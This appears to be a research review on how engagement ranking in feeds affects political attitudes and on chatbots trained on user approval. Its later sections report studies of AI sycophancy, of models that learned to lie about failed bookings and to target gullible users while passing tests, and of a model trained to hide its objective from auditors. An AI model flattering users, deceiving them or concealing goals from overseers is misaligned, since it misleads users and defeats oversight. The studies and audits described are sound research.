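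The distinction doesn't reconcile all the findings, because Twitter's ranking also amplified posts that readers placed further from the political centre. The increase was 0.24 standard deviations, the same as for hostility. The average remained low, rising from 0.15 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 means left or right and 2 means far left or far right, but the effect was not limited to insults from moderates.

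Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored the politics of whole YouTube channels, so an angry video from a mainstream channel counted as moderate. YouTube could have amplified hostility throughout their experiments without affecting their results. Researchers could check by rating the hostility of the videos the automated accounts watched and comparing those YouTube recommended with those the real viewers chose.

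## Whether engagement ranking changes political attitudes

A feed can show people divisive posts without making them more divided. Someone who reads an insult aimed at the other party may come to dislike that party more, think less of whoever wrote the insult, or already dislike the party so much that one more insult makes no difference. In the February 2023 audit of Twitter, people felt slightly worse about the other side just after reading the posts Twitter had picked for them, but that feeling may not have lasted until the next day.

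To look for lasting effects, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds for days or months and then survey them. Many researchers measure affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the opposing political side rather than disagreement about policy. They often use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

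The best-known experiment took place during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left the others on the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement about issues or political knowledge.

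The experiment is good evidence that three months of a chronological feed does little to change people's politics. It is weaker evidence that hostile posts are harmless, because the switch changed several things at once. Seeing less abuse may have made people warmer towards the other party, while seeing more political posts and unreliable news may have made them colder. Most participants had presumably used the ranked feed for years, and the experiment could not measure how that had already affected them.

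### Meta's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the ranking during the experiment, so the ranked feed was not Facebook's normal one. Meta intended these "break glass" measures to slow the spread of viral content and increase the moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*. The election fell 40 days into a study of about 90 days, so changes made right after it would have affected more than half of the period. Meta has not published the exact timing of most of the changes.

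Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. If the same drop affected Guess and colleagues' measure throughout the experiment, then without it the share would have been about 22% lower in the ranked feed, not 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods they studied only partly overlap. A surge in election misinformation may also have hidden some of the drop.

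The experiment compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed milder than usual, the experiment may have missed a difference in attitudes that exists in ordinary times. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but did not report that the ranking had changed during the study.

The dispute has since widened. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which answers two of the study's authors, objects to research in which a company controls the data and can alter the system under study. This objection to the method is fair, but nobody has shown that Facebook's normal ranking would have changed people's attitudes.

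### Switching the ranking on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided this dependence by paying American X users to stay on one of two feed settings that anyone could choose. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and ended with 4,965 participants. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so some switched the ranking on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

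The table shows the effect of each switch compared with carrying on as before, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

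The first four effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are.

When asked to rank policy issues, people who had switched engagement ranking on gave more priority to those that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their average score was 42.5%, compared with 37.8% for those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. Individual scores move in steps of a third, so about one person in seven moving up a step would produce this difference. People who switched engagement ranking on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

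People's opinions on current events therefore changed, but their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect, and a lack of data doesn't explain why. About 3,760 participants had started on the ranked feed, three times as many as had started on the chronological one. If switching the ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, an index of all the policy and news questions should have moved about 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. It moved 0.02 in the conservative direction, which is well within the range expected by chance.

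### The accounts people keep

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed includes posts by conservative activists whom a user doesn't follow. If she follows some of them, their posts also appear in her chronological feed, so she will still see them if she later switches the ranking off.

The researchers checked which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed after the experiment. Those who had switched the ranking on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

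This could help explain the Facebook result, because people there also kept their friends and followed pages when they lost the ranking. It also fits a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. Leaving the site also removes posts from followed accounts.

The explanation may be wrong, because the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default and may react differently to ranked posts. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Many of these people had probably also used the ranked feed before, since it was the default, so the experiment may have measured the effect of returning to it rather than encountering it for the first time.

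The experiment also did not vary whom people followed separately from which feed they used. The new accounts may have changed people's opinions, or people whose opinions had already shifted may have looked for accounts that agreed with them. A better test would switch the ranking off for everyone in a group and, for a random half of them, also hide the accounts they had found through it.

### An engagement objective or a political one

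The posts in X's ranked feed are mixed evidence on whether X designed its ranking to make people more conservative. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common, but the share of posts from entertainment accounts rose by more percentage points than either. The share from liberal activists rose by 3.1 points and the share from conservative activists by 2.8, although the conservative activists' increase was larger relative to their starting share. The ranked feed also cut exposure to liberal and conservative news outlets by slightly over half each, and the cut to conservative outlets would be surprising if X had built the ranking to promote conservatives.

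The ranked posts also had nearly five times as many likes on average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. He suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention. This is plausible. Before Musk bought the company, Twitter's ranking already favoured the mainstream right in most of the countries studied.

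The number of likes can't distinguish an engagement objective from a political one, though, because posts also collect more likes when the ranking shows them to more people. Researchers would need to compare conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If X still ranked the conservative ones higher, engagement could not be the whole explanation. Outsiders did not have those predictions in 2023.

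The change in users' opinions is weaker evidence about the system's objective than its choice of posts. X's published formula has no term for what a user thinks about Ukraine. Changing opinions would look more like an aim of the system if the ranking reduced engagement to do it, as some simulated recommenders do when they show people unpopular articles to polarise them. In this experiment, engagement rose along with conservative opinions, so there was no sign of that trade-off. The shift in opinion is probably a side effect of how the ranking chose posts, whether it chose them for engagement alone or because of some political preference.

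### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching people from one feed to another changes the politics, entertainment and news they see all at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only where hostile political posts appeared in X's ranked feed. Their browser extension intercepted and reordered each participant's feed before it was displayed, which added about three seconds when the feed first opened.

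A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and gave the post one point for each attitude it expressed. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the study. After three days with a normal feed, some participants spent a week with hostile posts moved far down their feeds, while others had extra hostile posts added from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the researchers didn't reorder.

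| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, in degrees | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. This comparison conveys the effects' size but could mislead readers about how long they last, because the researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while using X, but those differences were no longer significant in the final survey. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science* in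 2025, reports a shift of two points with no detectable difference between the parties.

The experiment shows that hostile posts can change how people feel about the other side, but not that engagement ranking put those posts in the feed. In the researchers' data, hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts overall got more than non-political ones. Engagement ranking may therefore increase hostility partly by showing people more political posts.

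The effect of the ranking itself on people's feelings is hard to estimate from this experiment. In the February 2023 audit, which defined hostility differently, the chronological feed had about 27% fewer hostile posts than the ranked one. If the effect is proportional to the change in hostile posts, results from the group that saw fewer of them suggest that switching to a chronological feed would make people about 0.6 degrees warmer. Results from the group that saw more suggest that the ranked feed would make people nearly 4 degrees colder. The estimates are far apart because adding a few hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing almost all of them, possibly by chance, as the groups were fairly small. The lower estimate fits better with the experiments on Facebook and X, in which switching feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

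### What people think others feel

Before William Brady and colleagues ran the experiment in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a referee warned them that feeds usually affect attitudes by much less than the 0.10 standard deviations their design could detect. The referee cited an effect of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, from a study of 17,635 people, as one of the larger effects in the field.

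Brady and colleagues studied 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, participants used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed that limited the influence of extreme users. The researchers wrote the ranking themselves, so they knew that the engagement-based feed did not include an owner's hidden preference.

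That feed still amplified moral outrage, by nearly 80% after the election compared with the chronological feed, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Exploratory tests found no significant rise in political sectarianism and no detectable change in how extreme people's views on issues were, according to a reading note on *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

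Someone can therefore come to believe from her feed that everyone around her hates the other party without starting to hate it herself. This could still affect politics, for instance if she stops talking to neighbours she wrongly assumes despise her. Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks may be too short for a false belief about others to change a person's own attitudes.

### Short sessions on YouTube and a simulated network

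In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations instead of a social feed. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos. Some participants got politically balanced recommendations, and others got recommendations slanted towards one side. Even heavy slanting had only limited effects on their policy opinions.

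These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few one-sided videos quickly convert people. They provide much less evidence about the effects of years of watching, a limit reflected in the title. The researchers varied the political slant of the recommendations, not their hostility, so the results don't conflict with those of Piccardi and colleagues.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested whether social networks would have similar problems without engagement ranking. They simulated a simple network whose users were language models that could post, repost and follow one another. The simulated users sorted themselves into like-minded groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and posts from more partisan users spread further. The researchers then tried six remedies, which helped only modestly. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly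 but increased the advantage of extreme content.

The simulation suggests that people's choices about what to repost and whom to follow can produce some of the harms usually blamed on ranking. This is consistent with the X experiment, where followed accounts were important. But language models playing partisans may behave more like caricatures than like real people, who have interests outside politics. Reposts are also a kind of engagement, so the simulated network did not fully remove engagement's influence. The simulation measured who connected with whom and what spread, not whether real people came to dislike each other more.

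### Why the results differ

The experiments with real users changed different things and looked for different effects.

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, on X | 7 weeks | Opinions more conservative, feelings about parties unchanged |
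| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, on X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved within X's ranked feed | 1 week | Feelings about the other party changed by about 2 degrees |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube | Short sessions | Limited effects on policy opinions |

Piccardi and colleagues detected an effect in one week, while Guess and colleagues detected none in three months, so longer exposure alone doesn't explain the different results. How much each experiment changed the amount of hostile content probably matters more, since removing nine in ten hostile posts is a much stronger intervention than switching to a chronological feed that still contains most of them.

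The result also depends on which attitudes a study measures. People may revise their view of a criminal investigation after a few weeks of new arguments more readily than their feelings about a party, which rest on years of experience. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about parties, they would have reported that X's ranking had no political effect. The Facebook study asked about issues as well, so its lack of an effect must have another explanation. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different users, political content and rankings. The Facebook participants also all started with the ranking on, and switching it off had no detectable effect on X either.

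All these experiments may miss effects on society as a whole. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person, but are poor at detecting changes caused by people influencing one another. For example, if engagement ranking leads politicians to attack their opponents more harshly, people with a chronological feed will read those attacks too, and comparing them with people who have a ranked feed may show no difference.

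A platform could test for such effects by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions and leaving it unchanged in others. The experiment would probably underestimate the effect of a nationwide change, because national politicians would keep writing for the regions where attacks still reached more people.

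## Chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbot companies want their models to give helpful answers, but a computer can't measure helpfulness directly. They therefore train the models partly on whether people approve of the answers. Approval becomes a proxy for helpfulness, just as engagement is a proxy in a recommender feed. A model trained this way may learn to flatter users and to agree with them when they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

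### How ratings become a reward

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

People can't rate every answer, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a number r, so that

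P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Raters compare two answers, one that agrees with him and one that corrects him. If they prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, its reward is 0.41 higher than the correction's.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a gap. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, with only these two answers available,

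odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap),

where β is how hard the training pushes for reward. The table assumes that the model agreed with the man 30% of the time at first.

| Training pressure (β) | Chance that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Even if raters prefer agreement with a user's claim over a correction only six times in ten, training on their preferences can produce a model that agrees almost always. If they slightly preferred the correction, the same training pressure would push agreement towards zero. A model that almost never agreed with the claim before training would change very little under moderate pressure.

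The developers' ideal objective here is a helpful answer, and their design objective is a high reward. A model that flatters the man may be pursuing the design objective perfectly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. In this example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30% but would not remove the existing agreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

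In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, a few days after releasing it. The update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, like the predicted actions in X's formula. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

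Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to see whether the sycophancy went away.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but those tests counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, which favored a model trained to earn them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

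The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. In it, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

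OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*User Detection and Response Patterns*, a study of what people say about ChatGPT, found that many users considered its flattery a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is evidence against this, at least for such extreme flattery. But OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the measures in its A/B tests, so engagement can influence which model it launches. It has not said how much these patterns counted in the decision to launch this update.

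### Training on simulated users

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns if user ratings are its reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated conversations and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the process.

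The experiments covered four kinds of situation. In the first, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In the second, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the third, people were unsure whether to try something risky, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. In the fourth, the model learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

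At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with users of whom only 2% would reward it. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the others suitable advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, some of which suggested that the person was gullible. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

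An auditor who posed as an ordinary user would probably have missed this. In the 2% experiment, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Its written reasoning was also unreliable, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The remedies tested had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples barely changed the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking experiment, though, the filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

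These experiments show that a model can learn harmful behaviour from such a reward, but they don't measure how often this would happen with real users. Williams and colleagues accept that some of their simulated users were unrealistic, especially those who always had a good experience after making a harmful choice. But the model did not need to plan long-term to learn this behaviour, since the training covered only one or two exchanges at a time. When the researchers tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

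### How much ratings are to blame

Later studies suggest that ratings explain only part of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a true claim, from agreement where a correction was needed.

In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. In Community Alignment, which collected ratings from people in five countries, the two figures were almost equal. The collections differed more when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable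 one. A developer can therefore get a different reward by asking different people or asking them differently.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that ratings teach models to flatter. That fairly describes the ratings, but even a small preference for flattery can have a large effect if training optimizes for it strongly enough, as the Great Wall example shows.

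Better evidence comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which used three tests to measure sycophancy in three models with published training data, before and after they learned from preferences. By the end of the earlier stage, in which models learn to imitate good answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. However, these models did not learn from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings by users of a live product, so the study does not test OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o.

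The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that before any chatbot training, models already give weight to a claim in the user's question. They give it more weight if it comes from a professor, which is often reasonable. But models mostly began dropping correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" only after later training.

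*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 model lineages, each leading from early training to a released model, through 741 saved versions. In most lineages, the models gave way to such objections before the later training began. That training then strengthened the tendency in some cases and weakened it in others. The two studies' results may differ because Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer, whereas Yao and colleagues let the model write its own. A model may abandon an answer more easily if it would not have given that answer itself.

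Developers can also cause sycophancy by giving a chatbot a warm personality. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the prompt included a user's belief.

A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI has also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though in 2025 it had no evidence that this was common.

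### Published rules and measured behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to flatter people or try to maximise engagement. These documents show what a company says it wants, but they affect a model only through its training and instructions. OpenAI says that following the Model Spec is one consideration when it designs rewards. It has not published how much weight each consideration gets, so outsiders are in much the same position as readers of X's January code.

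In tests, chatbots have fallen short of these rules. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues tested 11 leading models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases where the forum had decided that the writer was wrong. In one case, someone had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. The 51% figure needs some care because the researchers picked cases with that verdict, and a person chosen at random would also have sided with some of those writers.

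The researchers then had about 2,400 people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those given an affirming chatbot became surer they were right and less willing to apologise. They also rated its answers as better and more trustworthy, and were more likely to want to use it again, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI that says ‘you’re right’ could be dangerous*. Making the chatbot's tone more neutral did not change the results, so a company can't solve the problem just by removing compliments.

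A company that picks the model people return to most may therefore pick one that flatters them, even if its published rules forbid flattery. The study shows that this incentive exists, but it doesn't show that any company has acted on it. None of the companies commented directly on the findings, though OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

### Searching for a concealed objective

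Flattery is fairly easy to notice in conversation, but a model can also learn to conceal an objective. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find one. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the company trained a version of Claude to seek high ratings from reward models instead of from people. It taught the model 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher ratings for including chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. It then trained the model to hide its objective when questioned. The trainers had chosen this objective, so it was hidden only from the auditors.

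Of the four teams that investigated, three had the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. One useful technique was to make the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to hide the objective only when writing as the assistant. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the exercise can't show which mattered more.

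Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and many agents pooling their findings succeeded 42% of the time. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were both important. The researchers had used this task while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

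*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with an open model and gives better evidence that the model had learned a general objective. The researchers trained the model on text about all the quirks but left five out when they trained it to act on them. The model began to exploit those five as well, so "please the reward model" describes its behaviour better than a list of the habits it had practised. The trick of having the model write the user's message did not work on this version.

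Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden behaviours without looking inside it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 concealed behaviours, and had an AI investigator make ten guesses about each model. The investigator reliably found flattery through ordinary chat. It found a habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64 attempts, and in 41 when it also had summaries of longer test conversations. Across all the behaviours, tools that tried many different prompts worked better than tools that examined the model's internal activity. However, the best prompting tools need control over the format of the prompt or the opening words of the reply, which a public chatbot doesn't offer. The investigator succeeded about 36% of the time with ordinary chat alone, compared with 58% with the best tool.

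### Writing content and selecting it

Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told KIOS that chatbots and social media both "drive engagement by creating addictive, personalized feedback loops". The incentives are similar, but a feed selects content that people have written, while a chatbot writes its own.

Auditors can compare the posts that a feed such as X shows with all the posts available to it. They can't do this with a chatbot, because it can write something new for each user, such as praise for a poem that nobody else has read. Cheng and her colleagues instead used human answers as their baseline, and the studies of training used earlier versions of the same model.

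The two systems also need different repairs. If X lowers the weight on replies, its ranker can order the next set of posts differently without retraining. A chatbot's reward affects the model during training, so changing the reward's weights does nothing to a model already in use. OpenAI could soften the flattery with new instructions, but it had to restore an older model to remove the update's effects.

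Chatbots and feeds also get different evidence from users. An angry reply on X may count in favour of a post the user hated, whereas a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer usually means the user liked it. Ratings are closer to stated preferences than replies are, but they can still reward the wrong thing. A feed that used ratings instead of predicted replies might show users fewer posts that provoke them and more that take their side, as reordering Twitter feeds by stated preferences did.

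## Ways to change what a feed pursues

A platform can change what its feed optimizes for by putting a quantity other than engagement into the scoring formula. That may not be enough, because the company also sets objectives elsewhere. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which companies set objectives, drawing on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms and several research institutions.

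| Level | What it decides | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula | Which posts rank highest | Predicted clicks |
| Launch | Which new versions go live, after one or two weeks of testing | Change in clicks |
| Holdback | Whether a team met its goals over 6 to 12 months, compared with users who never got its changes | Change in daily users |
| Company | What the whole business or a team aims for | Daily users, revenue |

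If a company adds predicted satisfaction to its formula but still launches whichever version gets the most clicks, it may end up reducing the weight on satisfaction towards zero after testing. Most proposals researchers have tested change only the formula.

### Quality scores and survey answers

A quality score rates a post the same way for every viewer, for instance as clickbait or informative. The rating can come from paid raters, a model that imitates them, or a written rule. Most large platforms already give such scores substantial weight, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

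The effect of quality terms on engagement depends on how long a company waits before measuring it. Facebook ranked the feeds of a random group of users with a formula that had fewer quality terms. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, so a company running only a short test would have had reason to drop the terms. After two years, they were less active than other users.

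Platforms can also rank by predicted survey answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. A typical question is whether a post was worth the user's time. The predicted answer has its own weight in the formula, like a predicted reply. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term user retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

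A predicted answer is a proxy for the actual answer, which is itself a proxy for what the person wants. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, a post whose prediction is two standard deviations above average gets actual answers only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Random errors would matter less over a whole feed, but some errors are systematic. Several platforms found that the same model's accuracy differed by subject, for example between cats and politics.

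The wording of survey questions also matters. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Asking whether a post is "worth your time" sets such a low bar that the answers hardly separate good posts from very good ones. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was partly a way to justify demotions the company already wanted to make.

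Questions about single posts also miss what people want from a feed as a whole, such as balance, just as clicks do. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young adults built feeds that they found more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement. The researchers excluded people whose stated and revealed preferences agreed, so the study can't show how common dissatisfaction with engagement-based feeds is.

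### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. A simple version multiplies the predicted chance that someone on the left will approve of a post by the chance that someone on the right will.

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 0.03 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |

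A feed that ranks by average approval puts post A first, but a bridging feed puts post B first because its score includes agreement between groups. The designers of a bridging feed therefore have to decide which groups count.

Early evidence comes from a 2020 Facebook study, which found that comments with a politically mixed audience were usually of much higher quality than those that only one side engaged with. Twitter used the same idea in the system now called Community Notes to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts. Its researchers found in 2022 that notes with support across the divide did better on helpfulness and on correcting false information.

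A feed is a harder case than a note because readers who disagree about politics can still agree that a note is accurate, while a post may matter a great deal to one group and annoy another. A minority's complaint about how the majority treats it would score poorly under the product rule, even if the complaint is fair.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test of such ideas. A browser extension changed the feeds of American volunteers on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the analysis to one of five new rankers or to the platforms' own ranking. They chose three of the new rankers through a competition and picked the other two themselves. Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded those two, which used its classifiers.

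| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
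| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

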